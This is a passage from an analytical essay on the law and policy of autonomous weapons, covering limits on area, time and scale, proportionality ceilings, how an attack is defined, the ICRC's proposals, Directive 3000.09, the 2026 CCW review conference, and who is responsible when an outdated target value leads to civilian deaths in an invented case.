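The formula is Nh = Nv + Np + 1, where Nh is the number of humans, Nv the number of vehicles, Np the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. 200 munitions with one payload each would therefore need 401 people. Few forces would assign that many people to expendable drones, so the more weapons a force launches, the more it has to rely on limits set beforehand.

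Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether technology could make strict limits unnecessary. Some thought more capable weapons would need less control during an attack, while others thought the law requires human judgment however capable the weapon is. The answer may differ for the two purposes of these limits. Better sensors would make it less important to keep a weapon away from civilians, because the weapon could detect them and hold fire. They would do much less to keep the commander's judgment valid, because a weapon that recognises every tank may still have no information that an assault has been cancelled.

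### Cook's test

Many states and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on what this means. In *Taming Killer Robots*, US Air Force lawyer Cook (2019) proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment. Time runs from when people can no longer abort or divert an attack to the last moment the weapon could strike. Geography covers the area's size and character, so a large stretch of open sea may pose less risk than a few city blocks. Discernment is how carefully the weapon distinguishes between possible targets, and between the circumstances of possible strikes, before it attacks.

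Reviewers would consider the three factors together, and a weapon that did badly on one or two would have to do well on the rest. Cook applies the test to several weapons:

| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel land mine | Practically unlimited | A few feet each, but usually laid across large areas | None | Likely to fail, unless civilians are absent and someone later removes it |
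| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | Tracks a designated target | Does well |
| Planned US submarine-hunting vessel | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but presumably narrow | In between, depending on how it is used |

Land mines show why an area limit is not enough without a time limit. Each mine endangers only a few feet of ground, but Cook attributes more than 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979 to mines laid during the Soviet war. For the submarine hunter, Cook suggests regular contact with an operator, a smaller patrol area or a narrower description of its targets.

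Cook expects critics to object that states would exploit the grey areas and argue endlessly about how to weigh the factors. Cook's reply is that proportionality is just as vague, and that lawyers and judges are used to weighing several factors at once. This is fair, but the test also lets good discernment make up for a long time without control, and recognising a target does not establish whether it should still be attacked. A vessel that lost contact on its first day could correctly identify an enemy submarine on day 80 and attack it during a ceasefire that began on day 60. Time therefore probably needs its own maximum, whatever the weapon scores on the other factors.

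### How much counts as one attack

Commanders must judge proportionality for each attack, so it matters how much of a weapon's activity counts as one attack. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, who helped design the targeting system based on a ratio of harm to advantage, rejects treating every shot as a separate attack, because the commander would then have to judge every shot, which rules out autonomous weapons altogether. He also rejects treating everything after one activation as a single attack, because one judgment could then authorise a great deal of force.

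The Asser Institute (2024), where Kwik works, describes four possible definitions of an attack: a single shot, all the shots at a single target, a burst of shots at a small group, or all the shots at targets that share some characteristic (a "signature"). In its example, a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon at noon, and the weapon fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

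Counting shots gives 13 attacks that day, and counting targets gives eight. Under a signature definition, the whole day could count as one attack, because every target was a tank. Kwik would group strikes by how close they are in time and space, which gives five attacks. Presumably the strikes on the platoon form one attack, and the strikes on each tank guarding a separate route form another.

The choice can reverse the proportionality result. In this invented version, destroying one tank justifies one expected civilian death. Seven of the eight tanks have no civilians nearby, but the fourth tank in the platoon is beside a house, and the two shots needed to destroy it would cause three expected deaths.

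| What counts as one attack | Expected deaths | Deaths justified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first shot at the fourth tank | 1.5 | Unclear, because this shot alone would not destroy the tank | Unclear |
| All shots at the fourth tank | 3 | 1 | Excessive |
| All shots at the platoon | 3 | 4 | Within the limit |
| All shots at tanks that day | 3 | 8 | Within the limit |

Under the broader definitions, the military advantage from the strikes that endanger nobody helps justify the one that endangers the family. This may be reasonable if the platoon is a threat only as a whole. But if destroying the other three tanks would stop the platoon, the fourth strike adds three expected deaths for almost no military gain. The duty of precaution would then require the weapon not to strike the fourth tank, even if the law treats the whole engagement as one attack. A weapon that checks only the total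 for the platoon would not detect this, so it should also check each strike.

Limits on area and time affect which strikes can plausibly be grouped as one attack. Strikes within one square kilometre and ten minutes can reasonably count as one attack, but strikes spread over 100 square kilometres and 24 hours usually can't. Kwik's method also affects how often a commander must verify targets again and consider cancelling, since these duties arise for each attack.

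### Limits on the total

A ceiling of one expected death per tank allows sixty expected deaths over sixty tanks. Assessing the strikes together does not reduce this number if the permitted harm rises with every tank. The sixtieth tank may also be worth less than the first, because the earlier strikes change the battle. If destroying the first ten tanks stops the assault, the others may already be retreating, but a ceiling fixed at launch still permits the same harm for each one.

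A commander can limit the total harm by giving the weapon a budget of expected deaths. With a budget of five and each strike expected to cause 0.4, the weapon could make 12 strikes and would have to refer the thirteenth. A group of weapons would need radio links to share a budget. If the commander instead divided the budget beforehand among sixty munitions, each would get about 0.08 expected deaths, and none could make a strike expected to cause 0.4, even if only five of them found a target.

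Limiting the number of strikes is cruder, but it still limits harm when the estimates are wrong. If the true harm is three times the estimate, sixty strikes with a ceiling of one estimated death each could cause 180 expected deaths, while five strikes could cause 15. The force could also require a pause after the fifth strike until someone has checked the results. A loitering munition that destroys itself on impact can strike only once, but a force can still launch sixty of them.

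The proportionality rule applies to each attack and doesn't limit total civilian harm over a day or a campaign. The ICRC nevertheless wants states to limit the scale of an autonomous weapon's operation as well as its duration and area. Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli military removed its own daily limit, which shows how easily a command can drop a limit it has set for itself.

### Where the limits fail

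Civilians can enter a weapon's permitted area after launch, and some weapons have no sensor that could detect them. Someone can watch the approaches with a drone and order the weapon to stop, but this requires a communications link to the weapon. Without one, the commander needs a wide empty margin around the area and a time limit shorter than the time people would take to cross that margin.

The weapon must also locate itself accurately. An enemy can jam satellite navigation or send false signals that make the weapon miscalculate its position. A square of 10 square kilometres is about 3.2 kilometres across, so if the calculated position is wrong by one kilometre to the east, about a third of the ground the weapon searches lies outside the approved square. The staff could keep the weapon a kilometre inside every edge, but that would leave only 1.4 square kilometres to search. The same margin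 in a square of 100 square kilometres would leave 64. Navigation errors therefore give commanders a reason to set larger areas, which usually increases the danger to civilians.

A time limit can help enforce an area limit, because position errors often grow the longer a weapon flies without a satellite fix. A fail-safe could also block attacks once the possible error exceeds the margin. But the weapon may not detect false satellite signals, so it needs a second way to check its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images.

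Commanders can also make limits so wide that they hardly limit anything. For example, an officer could enter 100 square kilometres and 24 hours on every launch order. Draft text at the UN talks would confine these weapons to a "defined perimeter", as Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) report in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, but that perimeter could enclose an entire province.

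The design of the controls may make a difference. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch organisation PAX, note that some existing weapons require the user to set new limits for each mission, while others offer preset modes. Setting new limits forces the user to think about the mission. A force could also require a more senior officer to approve any mission above, say, 50 units of exposure. An officer could avoid this by splitting a mission of 2,400 units into sixty missions of 40, so the rule would have to apply to the total exposure from repeated missions in the same area. Splitting a mission is still worthwhile if someone rechecks the area and the targets' value before each launch.

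Tight limits can also make a weapon less useful. Cook gives three reasons for using weapons that act without people: speed, defence against mass attacks, and operations without reliable communications. Tight area limits do little to reduce a weapon's usefulness when it protects a ship or base from incoming missiles. They reduce it much more when the weapon has to find targets deep in enemy territory, and a submarine hunter that could search for only two hours would be nearly useless. Making a weapon less useful does not always benefit civilians, because a force that gives up a precise munition may shell the same area instead.

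### Loitering munitions

Loitering munitions are a hard case for limits on area and time because they are designed to wait over an area until a target appears. With some, an operator decides whether to attack, but human control over those that select their own targets depends heavily on the limits set before launch.

The Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours. A newer model, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to an article quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020). The same quoted article suggests that loitering munitions with set limits on their range could be a model for controlling autonomous weapons without constant monitoring.

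The longer endurance weakens that model unless the crew sets a shorter limit. If the munition could search throughout its flight, nine hours over the same area would give 3.6 times the exposure of two and a half. If a relevant change in the battle occurs every five hours on average, the chance of at least one before the search ends rises from 39% to 83%. The extra hours also have a clear military purpose. A radar crew that knows the munition can fly for only two and a half hours can switch its radar off for three hours. If a radar instead comes on at random, once every five hours on average, the longer search also raises the chance of catching it from 39% to 83%.

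The older defensive guns avoided much of this difficulty. Kayser and Pletsch explain that weapons like the Phalanx raised fewer concerns because they stayed in one position, had their users beside them and fired at simple targets in the sky. The crew could see the surroundings change and switch the weapon off. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes a move from such weapons to ones that cover larger areas, operate for longer and use more complex target profiles.

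Armed forces still use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, according to the ICRC's account from March 2026. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and people supervise almost all of them in real time. But this evidence covers autonomous weapons as a whole, and fixed guns and vehicle defences may account for much of the pattern. It does not show how large commanders make the search areas for loitering munitions, and armed forces rarely publish those areas.

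A cautious launch order for a munition that searches for radars, such as the Harpy, would exclude towns from the search area, end the search well before the fuel runs out, and name an empty place for the munition to come down if it finds nothing. Because the Harpy cannot detect people, the crew would also need recent evidence that nobody lives close to the sites where a radar might appear. If the enemy can set up a mobile radar beside any house in the area, the crew has no such evidence. Shortening the search from nine hours to two would then reduce the danger to the people in those houses but not remove it.

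## Do controls set in advance count as enough human control?

A Harpy crew that sets careful limits on area and time still has not looked at a particular radar and judged that destroying it is worth the danger to people nearby. The central dispute over human control of autonomous weapons is whether people can make that judgment in advance. Some lawyers think human decisions in programming and at launch are enough. The ICRC accepts such decisions as enough only within tight limits, and some scholars want a person to judge each attack unless states have agreed on an exception. Many campaigners also want states to ban certain autonomous weapons regardless of their settings.

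### Is judgment at launch enough?

Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the people who program an autonomous weapon, set its ceilings and launch it have exercised human control and are responsible for the result. The ICRC partly agrees, noting that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even though some people describe these weapons as making decisions. But it is stricter, concluding that the human must therefore be able to judge, at launch, every strike the weapon might make.

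In *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defends autonomous weapons against a different criticism. He argues that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and is free of anger and fear. Decades of psychological research suggest that few real people are like this in combat, and the crew of the USS Vincennes were not.

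Heller's argument is good evidence that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. It also supports setting values in advance, because an officer who sets a ceiling at six in the evening, with a lawyer present and no shooting under way, may judge better than a frightened officer at two in the morning. But the later officer may know that the enemy has called off the assault, which the first officer could not have known when setting the ceiling.

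A judgment made in advance can be calmer, but it relies on older information. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tired officer who judges each strike as it happens is wrong 20% of the time. A rested officer who sets a value in advance is wrong 5% of the time if nothing relevant has changed since, and 50% of the time if something has. If relevant changes occur every five hours on average, the advance judgment is wrong in 13% of strikes after one hour and 41% after eight. The two officers are wrong equally often when the value is about two hours old. The figures could easily be different, but the example suggests that whether judgment at launch is enough depends on how long ago the launch was.

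### Tight limits

The ICRC proposes that states limit the types of target autonomous weapons may attack and the duration, area and scale of their operations. States would allow their use only in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. They would also require effective human supervision, and the means to intervene in time and switch the weapon off or, where necessary, make it destroy or neutralise itself.

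This would make a sliding scale mostly unnecessary. If no civilians are present, advance judgment is enough because the hardest part of the judgment no longer arises. People still have to revise a target's value only when it falls so low that they should not attack at all, such as after a ceasefire.

The drawback is that an attacker loses strikes that the law would otherwise allow, such as the one on the tank in the orchard. Supporters of the sliding scale can reasonably object to this, but the ICRC can answer that the weapon's estimate of harm may be wrong, and that any errors in the estimate would carry over to a rule that relies on it.

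However, the ICRC does not rely on advance limits alone, and there are reasons to keep a human supervisor as well. Even within the limits, a person or object that nobody meant to attack may trigger a strike. The ICRC also argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to hack them, send them false signals and deceive them.

### A person for each attack

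The roboticist Noel Sharkey has distinguished five levels of human control over a weapon. In the valley they would look like this:

| Level | What the human does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | An officer studies the tank and the house, then orders the strike |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that software suggests | Software lists four tanks and the officer picks the one in the orchard |
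| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | The munition reports the tank beside the house and waits for an answer |
| 4 | Can veto the attack within a limited time | The munition will strike in 20 seconds unless the officer stops it |
| 5 | Takes no part after activation | The munition compares the expected harm with its ceiling and strikes |

A sliding scale works at level 5 for strikes within the ceiling, and referral moves the others to level 3.

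Amoroso, who rejects military advantage values, and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini build on these levels in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They propose that the stricter levels apply by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, and that a weapon may operate under looser control only if states have listed it as an exception in an international agreement.

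One account of human control gives the human three roles at every level. The human is a fail-safe who helps prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon goes wrong, someone a court can hold responsible, and a moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. Values set in advance work best for responsibility, because a system can record who set each ceiling and why. They work badly as a fail-safe, because a value an officer entered at six o'clock can't show that the "tank" the weapon finds at two is an excavator. It's debatable whether the officer has made a moral decision about the family in a nearby farmhouse. The officer didn't know about that family, but did decide how much risk any family near any tank may bear.

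People who set speed limits or approve vaccines also make decisions of that kind, and few would deny that they are acting as moral agents. But the public that bears those risks also benefits from the decision and can usually vote out whoever made it. Neither is true of families in a valley that an enemy is attacking.

If a person must approve each attack, there may not be enough time to do so. In 2003, a ban on firing without permission effectively ended the Patriot missile system's part in the war. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions could deal with missile defence, but states would have to agree on which exceptions to allow, and they have found it hard to agree on anything about these weapons.

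A person may also approve an attack without properly considering it, so the rule is useful only if they have time, relevant information and a real chance to refuse. Its effect depends on what counts as one attack. If all the strikes on a tank platoon count as one, a single approval could cover four tanks, including the one beside the house.

Human restraint is hard to reproduce with settings. The law limits how much harm an attacker may cause, but it does not oblige anyone to cause that harm. Soldiers sometimes hold back from lawful strikes because the target seems pathetic or the war seems nearly over. A weapon with a ceiling of one expected death will strike every time the estimate is 0.9. Heller would answer that soldiers also cause more harm than the law allows, out of revenge or panic, and that a weapon would not. Both effects are real, but nobody has measured which is larger.

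### Weapons that no setting would make acceptable

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is the unpredictable weapon, whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC is particularly worried about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation.

Schmitt and Thurnher hope that software will one day adjust the harm ceiling by itself. If a weapon learned during its mission how much harm to accept, no commander could say at launch what the ceiling would be later, and the ban would probably apply. By contrast, testers can work out what a weapon will do with a fixed rule, such as two expected deaths per tank in a group of ten, even if the rule is a bad one.

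The other kind is any autonomous weapon designed or used to target humans directly. The ICRC's legal reason is that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or surrendering, and no sensor reading reliably shows the difference. Adjusting the target's military advantage value does not help, because the law forbids killing someone who has surrendered, whatever the military advantage.

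A ban on autonomous weapons that target people can reasonably treat tanks differently, even though critics can point out that these weapons would still kill people, since destroying a tank usually kills its crew. A commander can predict before launch that a tank will remain a military target, even while its crew sleeps. A person's shape or heat provides very little basis for a similar prediction.

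Human Rights Watch's argument from dignity goes further, since it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, but it is harder to assess. People killed by artillery from 20 kilometres away are not obviously treated with more respect than people killed by a munition that found its own target. But somebody chose to fire the shell at that place, and people who find this choice morally important will not change their minds because the machine becomes more accurate.

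The ICRC cites precedents for both bans and restrictions. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before armed forces had used them widely. They first restricted anti-personnel mines, and many states later banned them completely. States can also withdraw from a ban, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the mine treaty in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

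### What the Pentagon requires

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Above all, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define one level of judgment as appropriate in every case or require a person to approve each strike.

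The directive requires tests and training that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within limits on area and time "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the 2023 version added area and other constraints. Neither sets a maximum, so a limit of a whole province and a week would satisfy the wording if that was what the commander intended.

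The policy requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The controls must show them the weapon's status and give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The policy does not mention rating the value of targets or setting a ceiling on civilian harm, so an armed service could follow it with or without a sliding scale.

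Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exceptions are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. Lowering the rating of tanks from 3 to 1 would presumably not require one. A new review would probably be needed if the software began to set its own ceilings, or if a munition approved for empty desert were sent into an inhabited valley.

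This mostly controls which weapons a force acquires, and it does little to fill the gap that Deveraux found in US policy on using them. A review done years before a battle cannot establish who will be available to lower a rating during it.

The directive's 2023 wording may also change soon, or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

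In a letter to the defense secretary that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a hurried revision if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The memorandum aims to speed up AI adoption, but it also requires the systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. Under a strict reading, a loitering munition that has lost its link is not controllable until the link returns, whatever values it carries.

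CSIS raises the separate problem of what the rules should count as a weapon. It proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The ICRC's papers leave out software that only helps people decide. Under this narrower approach, a program that suggests new ratings for tanks falls outside the rules on autonomous weapons, even though an officer who accepts a bad suggestion changes what 200 munitions may attack.

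### Which texts bind

The ICRC published its paper in October 2025, and the March 2026 version added a summary and some editorial changes. Neither version is legally binding. The ICRC interprets existing law as requiring commanders to judge all possible strikes before activation, though others read that law differently. It also proposes a new rule that would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

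The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments from 46 countries, passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in January 2023. The resolution supports having states prohibit weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate the rest. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations and do not bind governments.

A UN group of government experts has been drafting a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, duration, area and scale. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as heavily watered down.

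| Text | Legal force | What it adds on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binds the states that have joined it | Judge proportionality, take precautions, and cancel an attack when a problem becomes apparent |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Binds the US military as internal policy | Appropriate human judgment, and bounds of area and time that match the commander's intentions |
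| ICRC papers | Propose new rules and interpret existing ones | Two bans, plus limits on targets, area, time, scale and situations of use |
| Parliamentary Assembly's resolution | Recommends | A ban on weapons entirely outside human control, and regulation of others |
| UN expert group's draft | None yet | Context-appropriate judgment and control |

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it accepts that proportionality binds it as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. None of the texts in the table requires military advantage values or sets a numerical maximum for area or time.

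### The November 2026 conference

States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to review it. Seven of them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led a push to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counts all 98 as supporters. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the same 98 as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one.

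The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already governs these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

Løvold, a critic of the outcome, describes how the wording weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and under a sentence on its purpose, the protocol would mainly have clarified or codified existing law. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced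 "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

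Løvold seems right that the mandate legally commits nobody to anything. It may still have some value, because a detailed text on area, time and supervision could influence national rules even if it never becomes binding. But the wording that disappeared overnight would have pointed the experts towards actual limits.

### One outdated value

In an invented case, the staff rates tanks at 4 on the eve of an enemy assault because it expects the town to fall. The rating allows the weapon to accept three expected deaths, and it has no expiry time. At 9 p.m. the commander launches a munition to search the valley until 3 a.m. The enemy calls off the assault at midnight, and a report reaches the duty officer at 12:40 a.m. The officer may lower any rating without asking permission, but is busy with another sector and does nothing.

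At two o'clock the munition detects a tank beside a mill where three people are asleep. A strike would have a 90% chance of killing each of them, so the expected harm is 2.7 deaths, which is within the ceiling. The munition strikes, and all three die. By then the rating should have been 1, which allows 0.1 expected deaths, so the expected harm was 27 times what the staff's scale would have permitted.

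The commander can say that the rating was reasonable at nine. That may be a good answer on Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, but it is not on the ICRC's, because armies often call off assaults, and a commander who must allow for foreseeable changes should not have let a ceiling of three deaths stand for six hours. Even on the more lenient approach, leaving out an expiry time looks like a failure to take a feasible precaution, since the commander could have included one with almost no effort.

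The duty officer has a weaker defence. The report made clear that tanks in the valley had lost most of their value, and the officer knew that a munition with a high ceiling was searching an inhabited area. The officer did not know about the mill, but could have protected everyone in the valley with one message. National military law can punish this kind of neglect even when it is not a war crime, for example as dereliction of duty in the United States.

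Small changes to the facts shift most of the blame:

| What happened after midnight | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody was watching the column, so no report came | The commander, if watching it was feasible |
| The officer read the report and forgot about it | The officer, and superiors who gave one person too many sectors |
| The officer knew about the people in the mill and left the rating high on purpose | The officer, possibly as a criminal |
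| The officer sent the reduction, but faulty software discarded it | The developer, and the officials who tested and accepted the weapon |
| The enemy jammed the reduction | The commander who let the value outlast the link |

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. In *Autonomous weapon systems and responsibility gaps* (2023), the philosopher Nathan Wood objects that critics apply this argument to autonomous weapons as a class, even though these systems differ greatly. Responsibility is easier to assign when people set and record the military advantage values a weapon uses, because each limit can be traced to the person who set it. A more likely problem is that several people each make a modest mistake, and none of the mistakes seems bad enough to punish.

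### Excessive and clearly excessive

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes some disproportionate attacks a war crime, but its threshold is much higher than the one in Additional Protocol I. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers intentionally launching an attack while knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated".

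The word "clearly" excludes borderline cases in which reasonable commanders disagree. "Overall" suggests that a court should look beyond the immediate gain from a single strike. The accused must also have known that the attack would cause such harm, whereas the test in Additional Protocol I is what harm an attacker should have expected. Under the court's official list of the elements of each crime, the accused must also have personally judged whether the harm would be excessive, based on the information they had at the time. The provision applies only in wars between states.

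A prosecutor would probably fail to convict anyone in the mill case. At nine o'clock the commander believed that the tanks were about to overrun a town, so three deaths did not seem clearly excessive. The duty officer later learned that the tanks had lost their value, but had not launched the attack and did not know that it would kill anyone. The developer knew even less about that night. The strike may have been clearly excessive on the facts, but no one person both launched it and had the necessary knowledge.

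Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about or should have known about. This rule does not help much here, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. The munition is not a subordinate, and the duty officer's neglect is not a crime under the statute.

How much counts as one attack matters here too. Suppose a commander launches a hundred munitions, each of which makes one strike with a 40% chance of killing one civilian. The commander can truthfully say of any single strike that it would probably kill no civilians. But if the whole launch is one attack, the commander knew with practical certainty that civilians would die, and the question is whether about 40 expected deaths were clearly excessive.

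Without the high threshold, commanders might refuse to decide anything for fear of going to prison over an honest misjudgment. But the threshold also means that criminal law will rarely apply to failures to update. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. The general who presented the findings said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

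### The developer and the state

A developer who deliberately built a weapon to ignore its ceilings could face prosecution, but most software faults are accidents. Civil claims are difficult too. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's air-defence system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It held that neither the government nor its suppliers could face such claims over combat.

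Developers can also try to limit in advance how armed forces use their products. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy required vendors to accept "any lawful use". One can fairly argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. But a government that insists on deciding has less reason to blame the supplier when an officer enters a reckless military advantage value.

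A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying one guilty person. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. In the case of the mill, the commander, the duty officer and the officials who accepted the weapon all act for the state. The state therefore cannot easily defend itself by saying that the officer who launched the munition had not read a report that another of its officers had read.

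The state could still argue that it did not violate the law, because its commander's expectations at launch were reasonable. That defence might succeed if the law requires no further judgment after activation, and the three deaths would then be a lawful accident. But if the duty to take precautions continues while the weapon is in the air, the failure to lower the rating is a violation. Whether the families are owed anything therefore depends on when the law requires human judgment.

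Even then, the families usually have to depend on their own government to bring a claim under international law. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility.
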